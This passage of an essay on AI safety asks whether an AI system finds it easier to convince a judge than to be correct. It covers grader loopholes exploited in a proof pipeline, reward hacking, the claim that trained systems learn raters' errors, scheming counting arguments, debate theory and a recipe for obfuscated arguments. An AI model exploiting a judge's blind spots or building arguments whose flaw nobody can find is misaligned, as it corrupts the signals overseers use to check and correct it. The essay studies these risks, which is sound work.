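# Is Convincing a Judge Easier Than Being Correct? Arguments and Evidence for Capable AI Systems

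## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train many AI systems on a judge's verdicts. The judge, a person or a second AI model, accepts, rejects or scores what the system produces, and the developers adjust the system to produce more of what scored well. This works as long as the verdicts match what the developers want. But a judge can be mistaken, so a system can earn reward either by being right or by being wrong in a way the judge misses. Since at least 2018, researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) have disagreed about which takes less effort, and about whether the answer changes once a system is more capable than its judge.

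For example, a model given a hard theorem may find a correct proof, or it may write a proof with a false step that the grader misses. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline by Huang and Yang in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another copy grades it and lists its faults, and the writer revises, for around 20 rounds. On 28 of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the pipeline ended with a proof that its own grader scored 7 out of 7 in five separate calls. Most of these proofs were completely wrong, according to another grader that had a human solution for comparison. The count comes originally from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the problems. Dang and colleagues traced the false passes to a logical loophole in the grader's instructions, which the proof-writing model had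 exploited. The evidence is narrow, since it covers only 30 problems and one badly worded prompt, but the pipeline used a publicly available model that nobody had trained against this grader, and rounds of revision were enough to find the loophole.

Checking is also hard for people. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them in less than a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos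 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and human readers have to check the rest. These look like ordinary mistakes and don't show that the model had learned to persuade. They do show how much work falls on the judge when there is a lot of difficult output to check.

### Definitions

The judge is the person or model whose verdict determines whether an output is accepted or rewarded. The generator is the system that produces the output, and it is called a persuader when its task is to change the judge's mind. Optimization against a judge means using the judge's scores to train a generator or to select among its outputs. The Olympiad pipeline did this through revision and selection, without training.

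A convincing falsehood is an incorrect output that the judge accepts as correct. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge accepts. Sophistry means getting the judge to accept an output by means that don't depend on its being correct, such as a confident tone, flattery or intimidating notation. A correct answer can still involve sophistry if it flatters the judge, and an accidental error in a long calculation can produce a convincing falsehood without any sophistry. Neither term implies an intention to deceive. Reward hacking is the broader category of raising the score that a judge or scorer gives without doing the intended task better.

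The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for the true side than when arguing for the false side with equal skill. If the same persuader wins over 70% of judges when defending true claims and 55% when defending false ones, the truth advantage is 15 percentage points. Researchers who measure it usually tell the persuader which side to argue. In practice, a generator has to find the true answer first, and that may take most of the effort. A judge can therefore favour the true side in every contest between equally skilled persuaders and still reward a generator that stops trying to find the true answer.

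### How training on verdicts works

Developers rely on verdicts when they cannot simply show a system what to do. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, describes three levels of task difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks for a system to imitate. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can judge the result. In the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect.

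In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a sample of outputs. Because their time is expensive, developers train a reward model to predict their ratings and score outputs in bulk. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the outputs directly. In both methods, the generator produces several outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's internal parameters to make the higher-scoring outputs more probable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled their judge eight times for each mathematical solution. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to calculate the reward.

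The judge may itself be trained. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), mathematical experts scored sampled proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The developers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and score it on the same scale.

Errors that look harmless in a judge become important once a generator is trained against it. An automated proof grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) was too generous by more than one point in 10.8% of cases and too harsh in 12.2%, which is close to balanced. Training would probably upset that balance, because generous errors raise the generator's reward and harsh ones lower it. The researchers also read 50 solutions that the grader had badly misjudged, and found that it had treated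 fatal gaps as if they were only missing justification and had trusted elaborate but incorrect frameworks. A generator trained against the grader could learn to write proofs with both flaws.

### What an accepted output costs

A simple model measures effort by the number of attempts the generator needs. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt by the generator is correct, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a correct attempt, and *f* the false positive rate. On average, the generator needs 1/(*p* × *a*) attempts for each accepted correct output and 1/((1 − *p*) × *f*) attempts for each accepted incorrect one.

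A fairly good judge might have *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. On an easy problem, where 80% of attempts are correct, it takes between one and two attempts on average to get a correct output accepted and 100 to get a false one accepted. On a hard problem, where 1% of attempts are correct, the same judge accepts a correct output after about 111 attempts and a false one after about 20. With these invented figures, correct and false outputs take equally many attempts to be accepted when about 5% of attempts are correct.

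One reason to expect *f* to be low is that checking a proof seems easier than finding one. Dang and colleagues connect this intuition with the computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. They add that the intuition only supports a verdict of correct or incorrect. A grader that could not solve the problem itself cannot tell how serious a gap is, so its partial marks are a poor guide to progress.

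The model leaves out the most disputed matter, which is that a capable generator does not guess blindly. Greater capability should raise *p*, and so make being correct easier. It may also raise *f*, because a generator that can predict the judge's mistakes can tailor its incorrect outputs to them. Whether being convincing gets easier relative to being correct depends on which of the two rises faster, and the arithmetic cannot determine that.

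### Four questions that people run together

Claims about convincing falsehoods often slide between four questions, and an answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

- Do convincing falsehoods exist? For any judge who can err the answer is almost certainly yes, which is why existence alone proves little.
- Are they cheap to find? A false proof that would fool a particular grader may exist and yet take more work to construct than a correct proof.
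- Does training select them? Even a cheap falsehood will not spread if correct outputs score higher and come up more often. On the other hand, a trick that the generator stumbles on rarely can become common, because each reward makes it more probable.
- Can an opponent expose them? A judge who would accept a falsehood when reading alone may reject it after a critic, a system whose task is to find and state what is wrong with another system's output, has pointed to the faulty step.

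The Olympiad case shows whether convincing but incorrect answers exist and, for that one pipeline, how much effort they take to produce. It doesn't show the effect of training, since nobody trained the model on those verdicts. It shows almost nothing about the effect of an opponent, because the critic was the same grader that awarded the marks.

### Two positions

The best-known optimistic claim comes from Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hope, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as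 they can.

The reasoning is that a liar must defend a story at every point, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The judge also does not have to understand the whole subject. *AI safety via debate* illustrates this with a proof thousands of pages long. One debater claims that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and the dispute narrows to an inference simple enough for the judge to check. The debater cannot keep moving the accusation elsewhere, because it has named the *first* mistake. The paper also gives a formal result about idealised debaters and reports a small experiment on handwritten digits. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else of the image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit named in advance. The judge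 was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters. When the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. The result favours honesty, but even with the commitment the liar won on about one image in nine, against an opponent playing close to its best.

Irving and colleagues called the claim's truth in any given setting an empirical matter. They worried that people judge arguments by their prior beliefs, and that a much stronger debater could lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a rule in their proposal that judges automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. If it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one, an optimal debater never lies under this rule.

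The opposing worry is that a generator more capable than its judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Reward depends on the verdict, and the judge errs systematically, so as the generator outgrows the judge it gets better at producing outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. On problems too hard for the generator to solve, this may be the only way to earn reward. The judge cannot correct the problem because it is the one making the errors. Kenton and colleagues raise this worry about models trained under an older and weaker judge, where they found that reward rose while accuracy fell. They expect the same threat when people evaluate systems slightly beyond their own ability. Adding an opponent does not necessarily help. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. A particular concern is the obfuscated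 argument, a long argument with a false conclusion whose faulty step nobody in the debate can locate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the opponent can only guess where the error is in such an argument.

The two views are compatible, because Irving and colleagues compare lying with refuting a lie before a judge who hears both sides. They do not claim that it is easier for a generator with no opponent to produce the truth than a persuasive error. The disagreement is over whether a capable opponent can keep a judge weaker than both debaters from being misled, which depends on whether the flaws in an argument can be broken down into steps the judge can check.

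Philosophers had outlined this dispute by the fourth century BC. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), the orator Gorgias boasts that if he and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would appoint the orator. Socrates gets him to concede that the orator would be more persuasive than the doctor only to an ignorant audience. Socrates concludes that the orator needs only some device that makes him appear to the ignorant to know better than the experts. Aristotle is more hopeful in *Rhetoric*, where he writes that true things are by nature "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He allows, however, that some audiences cannot learn from even the most exact knowledge, and he recommends practice in arguing both sides so that a speaker can confute an unfair opponent. He also reserves the word "sophist" for a person with a certain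 moral purpose, whereas sophistry as defined above needs no purpose, because a training process can favour it without anyone intending it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method reaches all four questions, and each has a blind spot.

| Kind of evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting arguments | How many wrong outputs a judge would accept, compared with right ones | Whether a generator ever reaches them |
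| Formal models of debate | Conditions under which honesty is the winning strategy | Whether real judges and debaters meet the conditions |
| Studies of people lying | Whether a false story costs more effort to build and keep consistent | Whether the cost carries over to AI systems |
| Persuasion experiments | The size of the truth advantage for a given audience | What it costs to find the truth in the first place |
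| Experiments with opponents | Whether a critic or rival debater helps the judge | What happens once training adapts to the judge |
| Training experiments | Whether optimization selects convincing falsehoods | Whether the result holds for other tasks and far larger gaps in capability |
| Frauds on experts | That false claims can survive skilled human scrutiny, and for how long | How often fraud fails, since failed attempts attract little notice |
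| Deployed AI systems | That the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory | How much of it nobody has detected |

Most of the experiments also require researchers to know the right answers so they can count convincing falsehoods, but the worry is greatest where nobody knows them. Researchers work around this by putting the judge at an artificial disadvantage, either by hiding information from a competent judge or by using a weaker model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes drawbacks to both methods. Hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, but people who supervise a system that thinks better than they do may also be limited in their reasoning. A weaker model may reason so poorly about the arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise, and its weaknesses may not resemble human ones.

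## Counting arguments: how many wrong outputs would convince the judge

The simplest reason to expect convincing falsehoods is that so many exist. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this argument, which is that when we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The argument has five steps when applied to a judge.

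1. A question has few correct answers and a very large number of incorrect ones.
2. Every real judge accepts some share of the incorrect ones, however small.
3. A small share of a very large number can be larger than the whole of a small number.
4. So most of the answers that the judge would accept are incorrect.
5. So a system that earns reward for acceptance will probably give an incorrect answer.

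Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and only one is right. The judge accepts the right answer 95% of the time and each wrong answer 1% of the time. Across all 1,000 answers, the judge would accept on average about 10 wrong ones (999 × 0.01) and 0.95 right ones. So if an answer is picked at random and the judge accepts it, it is right only about 9% of the time. With a million possible answers and the same judge, an accepted answer would be right about once in 10,500 times. Essays and proofs have far more than a million wrong versions, but they also have many right ones, so the proportion of wrong versions to right ones matters more than the number of wrong ones.

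### What the generator is likely to produce

The first four steps hold up well. The fifth assumes that the generator picks answers uniformly, and no useful generator does that. If a generator puts 70% of its probability on the right answer, the same judge accepts a right answer in 66.5% of attempts (0.70 × 0.95) and a wrong one in 0.3% (0.30 × 0.01), so more than 99.5% of accepted answers are right.

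Odds make the relation clearer. With *p*, *a* and *f* standing for the same chances as in the earlier cost model,

odds that an accepted output is correct = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*f*.

In this example, the judge's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 95. A uniform guesser starts at odds of 1 to 999, so most of its accepted answers are still wrong. But if a generator is right a little more than 1% of the time, more of its accepted answers are right than wrong. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of possible answers.

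The same gap appears in a dispute about a different danger, scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a counting argument for scheming in a report. The argument is that schemers could have many different goals, while a non-schemer's motives must by definition be benign, so there are more possible schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parallel case. A neural network has vastly more internal settings that fit its training examples but fail on new ones than settings that succeed on both. Counting would predict that trained networks fail on new examples, but they usually don't. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments with the creationist claim that evolution could never have found working proteins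 because so few of the possible ones work. That reasoning fails because evolution does not draw proteins at random.

The network example is weaker than it looks, because engineers spent years developing methods that keep networks from merely memorising their data. The criticism is still sound within its limits, because a count gives at most a starting guess about a process we know nothing about, and we know something about how developers train AI systems.

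However, not all of that knowledge favours correct answers. Training moves probability towards whatever the judge accepts. A generator that begins with 70% on the right answer may shift away from it, depending on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Two different judges can both have a false positive rate of 1%. One is careless and has a 1% chance of accepting any wrong answer each time it sees one. The other has blind spots, so it always accepts ten particular wrong answers and always rejects the other 989. A uniform guesser has practically the same chance of fooling either judge.

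The two judges differ once a generator trains against them. With the careless judge, the right answer earns an average reward of 0.95 and every wrong answer earns 0.01, so training favours the right answer. With the judge that has blind spots, the right answer still earns 0.95, but ten wrong answers earn 1.00, so a generator that finds one of the ten earns more by being wrong. Even if the generator keeps 70% on the right answer and puts only the remaining 30% on those ten, an accepted answer is right only 69% of the time, down from more than 99.5%.

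Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that human judges are of the second kind. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal, he says human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly therefore learns to predict their errors too. He adds that a system can get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give the reward.

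Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal described earlier, disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal but accepts this point. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he lists as a known difficulty that an AI system trained on human scores will eventually learn the scorers' errors. Removing the errors from the training data may not help, he writes, because a system with a good model of people can use it to predict their judgments, and will then copy their errors in new situations. He doubts that any fixed reward is safe for an arbitrarily smart system to optimize as hard as it can, and he has the most hope for judges that grow smarter alongside the system in training.

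So neither of them relies on counting, and both expect a strong enough optimizer to find the judge's blind spots. They disagree about how soon that will happen and how much useful, checkable work AI systems can do first.

### What it costs to find a convincing falsehood

The effort needed to find a convincing falsehood matters more than the number of such falsehoods. Suppose that one wrong answer in 100 gets past the judge, and that solving the problem takes 1,000 tries. Finding a convincing wrong answer then takes about 100 tries, a tenth as many. The uniform guesser above has the same odds. The counting argument correctly describes the search effort of a generator that knows nothing about the question or the judge.

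Greater capability can reduce the effort needed to produce both right answers and convincing falsehoods. The ratio between the two efforts depends on which skill improves. Greater skill in the subject reduces both, while greater skill at predicting the judge mostly reduces the effort needed for the falsehood, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Generator | Tries to solve the problem | Tries to fool the judge | Cost of the falsehood |
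|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times cheaper |
| Has improved mostly at the subject | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times dearer |
| Has improved mostly at predicting the judge | 500 | 5 | 100 times cheaper |

If a generator solves a problem on its first attempt, a convincing falsehood saves no attempts, because producing one also takes at least one attempt. The incentive to produce falsehoods arises on problems at or beyond the limit of the generator's ability. Improving the generator raises that limit but doesn't remove the incentive, because people then give the system harder problems, which they are also worse at checking.

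Christiano reads Yudkowsky as expecting that AI systems able to do decisive technical work will also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano replies that minds with a roughly human mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and either could come first. He leans towards research because developers mainly train for it and build tools for it, and because many AI systems can collaborate on it while a persuader often works alone. The first reason is the weakest, because when the reward for research is itself a judge's verdict, training for research also trains the system to get work past the judge. Neither writer measures how hard research or persuasion is.

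A judge can also make itself harder to fool by checking each answer twice. If its mistakes are independent, requiring an answer to pass both checks cuts the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Fooling the judge then takes 10,000 tries, compared with about 1,100 to get a correct answer accepted. But checking again doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. In the Olympiad pipeline described earlier, the grader gave false proofs full marks in five separate calls.

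### Falsehoods that exist but cannot be found

Cryptographers distinguish whether convincing falsehoods exist from how hard they are to find. They study protocols in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. They call a protocol a *proof* if no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false statement with more than negligible probability. They call it an *argument*, or computationally sound, if this holds only for provers with realistic computing power. In an argument, convincing falsehoods exist, but finding one would take too long.

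Factoring has a check with no false positives. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The verifier multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with the original product, so no wrong pair passes, and a prover who cannot find the primes gains nothing by faking an answer.

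Many arguments rest on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, say of 256 bits. There are 2^1000 documents 1,000 bits long and only 2^256 fingerprints, so on average 2^744 of these documents share each fingerprint. Yet for a good hash function, the best known general method of finding two documents with the same fingerprint takes about 2^128 tries. At a billion billion tries a second, this would take about ten trillion years.

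In one well-known design, the prover rewrites a long proof in a redundant format where any attempt to prove a false statement contains errors in a sizeable share of places. The prover sends the verifier a fingerprint of the whole text. The verifier picks a few places at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they match the fingerprint. A prover who could find two texts with the same fingerprint could cheat by answering each request from whichever text suited. Such pairs exist in enormous numbers, so the counting argument is true of this verifier, but it is irrelevant because nobody can find them.

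This is the best reason to think that an imperfect judge could be good enough, but the comparison has limits. The security of these protocols rests on an unproven assumption that certain problems are hard, and it holds only up to some amount of computing power. Cryptographers can protect against more computing power by lengthening the fingerprint, because two extra bits double the cheat's work and add almost no work for the verifier. Nobody knows how to do the same for a human judge. An attacker can also study a person or a language model to learn which mistakes it tends to make, whereas studying a good hash function gives no known shortcut. A judge could therefore be computationally sound against today's generators and fail without warning against stronger ones.

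### Is checking easier than solving?

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether people can check an advanced system's output. Yudkowsky argues that a plan powerful enough to matter will rely on facts that people do not know, so they cannot trace its results. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who would not see why cold air comes out. If people can follow every effect of an AI system's plan before it acts, he writes, then the system is much weaker than humans in that domain. Christiano calls the claim that people could not verify such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in his experience of research and development, checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field.

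*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei) gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, and a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. But these examples compare the effort of checking with the effort of solving, and the incentive to be wrong depends on how hard it is to fool the check. A judge might check an answer in a tenth of the time it takes to solve the problem and still accept one wrong answer in 100.

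John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general principle that checking is easier than solving in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argues that the intuition comes from NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define roughly by how easy their solutions are to check, so saying that checking is easier within that class tells us very little. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it stops.

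A natural remedy is to make the generator justify its work. Commenters under Wentworth's post pointed out that someone who wants a program that stops can ask for one that obviously stops, and reject anything unclear. The judge then accepts fewer correct outputs in return for fewer false positives. A judge who accepts only one correct answer in ten, but also only one wrong answer in 10,000, multiplies the generator's odds of being correct by 1,000 instead of 95. This takes effort, and it fails where no correct answer is simple enough to be obviously correct.

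The commenters then discussed outputs designed to deceive. One argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Another replied that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out. The second commenter cited a competition for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where laypeople can quickly recognise the trick once they are shown it. Similarly, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

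Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, builds on the same difference in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people cannot reliably evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether the bug is real.

A judge usually needs to know more than that, though. Someone can demonstrate that a line contains a bug, sometimes by running the code, but the claim that a program contains no bugs covers every line and every input, and an AI system that reports flaws one at a time never establishes it. Some flaws may also stay hard to confirm after someone points them out, as in an obfuscated argument. One commenter suggested that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common. The reply was that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or 10 or 100, in fields where the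 truth eventually becomes known.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that if he researched any one of his possessions in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed chair and screen make his neck sore hours later, and he does not connect the soreness to them. Since buyers miss such faults, companies have little reason to fix them. Commenters objected that this shows only that checking is not *easy*. It can still be *easier* than producing, since a buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults could hardly build a better one. Wentworth answered that, for the risk from AI, one hard-to-verify property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it.

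The objection is right about delegation in general, because people do benefit from products they could not make and cannot fully assess. Wentworth's argument is stronger when the product has been optimized against the judge, because the remaining faults are the ones the judge does not see, however good the rest of the work is. How often that happens probably varies by field. In an exchange about *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to use AI systems for safety research, one commenter argued that evaluation loses its advantage whenever the main problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once it is optimized. The other replied that this depends on the technical domain, since recognising a good result is much easier than producing one in mathematics, physics and computer science, but only slightly easier in fields that rest on complicated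 judgments.

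## What formal models of debate prove

Debate is an attempt to get AI systems to point out flaws, which are often easy to confirm once someone has found them. Whether this protects the judge from being misled depends on what the debaters can find and what the judge can check. Several researchers have built mathematical models that set definite limits on both.

### The game, move by move

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei) illustrates the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. Alice cannot switch to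 Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska.

The debate follows one line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the temperatures and everything else relevant to the choice of destination. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score at the end, and the result of one game between strong players is evidence about all the moves they did not play.

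To find out how much a judge gains from debate, the formal model replaces the person with *H*, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. *H* can settle a wider range of questions as the number of statements it receives increases.

| Statements before the verdict | What the verdict settles | Class of questions |
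|---|---|---|
| None | Whatever *H* can work out alone | P |
| One, from Alice | Whether some statement by Alice convinces *H* | NP |
| Two | Whether Alice has a statement that convinces *H* whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Whether Alice can win the whole exchange against any replies | PSPACE |

The second row covers a generator with no opponent, which can prove its answer to the judge only if a short, checkable proof exists, as with a Sudoku. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it had to run, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

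Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question that would take far too long to check directly. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims 78,500. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she has to claim 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. Bob picks out the upper half as false, and Alice must then split that count in the same way. After 20 halvings she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Before that, the judge only has to add and subtract. If Alice had given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false half to pick out.

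### What optimal play assumes

Bob had to know which half was false, and the only sure way to find out was to count the primes himself. No computer could do that for a range of numbers hundreds of digits long. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that *H* is right about every statement simple enough for it to judge.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies, and they do not expect practical systems to answer everything in PSPACE. They also cannot show that nearly perfect play is nearly honest. They suggest that training might go in circles. Both debaters would learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one would go back to lying and win for a while. Their halving method also fails when the process under dispute involves chance. Alice could choose the random events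 in a simulation so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable.

### When the truth wins and when it loses

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, keeps the perfect debaters but limits how much the judge will hear. In its model, a world is an infinite list of features, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know the whole list each state an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time. They cannot gain by lying about a feature, because the judge can check it, so they can mislead only by choosing what to reveal. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that a debater chose it. A debater scores higher when the judge's final belief is closer to its own answer than to its opponent's.

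If each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that determine the answer, the judge reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of those features. Shorter debates also work fairly well when each feature is independent evidence. Each argument then adds to or subtracts from the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and each debater makes its strongest arguments first, so the judge's error comes only from the weaker arguments left out. Suppose the arguments on one side have strengths 3, 2 and 1, those on the other have 2, 1 and 0.5, and the judge starts at even odds. After two arguments each, the log-odds are 5 − 3 = 2 in favor of the first side, a probability of about 88%. With all six arguments they would be 2.5, or about 92%.

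An honest debater can lose when its case takes more turns than the debate allows. Suppose a claim is true only if 20 features are all present, and the judge gives each one an independent 50% chance. All 20 are present, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater reveals ten of them, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. With ten features still unknown, the judge gives the true claim a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the debaters can choose their answers, both do best by saying that the claim is almost certainly false, so training would teach them to agree on a falsehood.

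Kovařík and Carey also describe a stalling tactic. A dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, and the honest debater must spend one or more turns explaining the fix. They suggest that if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But this test would miss the 20-feature case, where the judge ends at 1 in 1,024 whoever speaks first.

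The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied similar contests much earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the parties may be vague or keep silent but cannot say anything false. A single seller is then enough for the buyer to decide correctly if the buyer knows what the seller could have disclosed and assumes the worst about anything missing, because silence leaves the seller worse off than disclosure. A single seller can still mislead a naive buyer, and adding more sellers does not generally help unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, whenever the naive buyer leans towards a wrong decision, some party would gain from the right one and can prove the facts.

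Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein added a limit on the listener's attention in *Debates and Decisions* (2001). Five issues each favour one of two sides, and the listener wants to back the side with the majority but can hear only two arguments. If one speaker gives both arguments, the listener is wrong in at least 4 of the 32 possible cases. Letting one side speak and the other reply reduces this to 3, provided the listener commits in advance to an odd rule that can treat the same reply as convincing against one argument and worthless against another. Both economic models assume that the parties can prove what they know and the listener understands the proof.

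### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most damaging counterexample, the obfuscated argument, came from debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a project in which people debated physics questions. The researchers changed the rules to stop several tactics that dishonest debaters had found. To counter ambiguity, for example, they introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a separate copy of its opponent. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

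In their recipe for building one, the debater starts with an answer it has to defend. It picks a related claim that would help support the answer, and that is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, then supports it with further claims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many false assumptions to argue from, and neither it nor its opponent knows which ones are false.

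Suppose such an argument has 100 steps, all necessary, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. If the judge checks 10 steps at random, there is a 90% chance that all 10 are correct. If the debaters instead halve the argument repeatedly, as with the primes, the honest debater has to guess at every split and reaches the false step about once in 100 debates. It can truthfully say only that any particular step has a 1% chance of being false.

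A dishonest debater who attacks a sound 100-step argument can say the same thing. If the judge initially considers the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding ten correct steps raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only about 53%.

Random checks work better on an argument that fails only when many steps are false. If 30 of the 100 steps had to be false for the argument to fail, ten random checks would miss all of them only about 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument that is short enough to search thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out an argument whose every step a layperson could check.

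If the debaters have limited computing power, debate loses most of what it seemed to offer. A judge can then trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use randomness. The debaters must be able to produce and check the whole argument themselves.

It is hard to tell how often the problem would occur in practice. Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they can tell, obfuscated arguments are possible for every physics question they studied, and they publish several examples. They don't report how many debates were lost this way, and they are less sure that the tactic adds much to simpler ones, such as evasion, in free-form debates. Still, people came up with these arguments while trying to win, and nobody had designed the game to produce them.

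### First reply: write out every step

One way to avoid obfuscation is to forbid arguments that the debaters cannot check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require one debater to write out its complete reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other debater names a step it believes is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. In the 100-step example, the honest debater can now read all 100 steps and point to the false one, because each step is small enough to judge on its own.

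People do not all give the same answer to a question of judgment, so the main version of the protocol works with probabilities. It proceeds as follows:

1. The first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes at the current step.
2. The debaters jointly generate a random number, which neither can control alone, and use it to settle the step according to that probability.
3. The second debater either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes the stated probability.
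4. If there is a dispute, the judge puts the question to people many times and compares their answers with the stated probability.

For example, suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine improves learning and excludes one study as clearly flawed. It states that three quarters of people would agree that the study is flawed. If its opponent objects, raters look at only that study, and the system wins if about three quarters of them agree that it is flawed.

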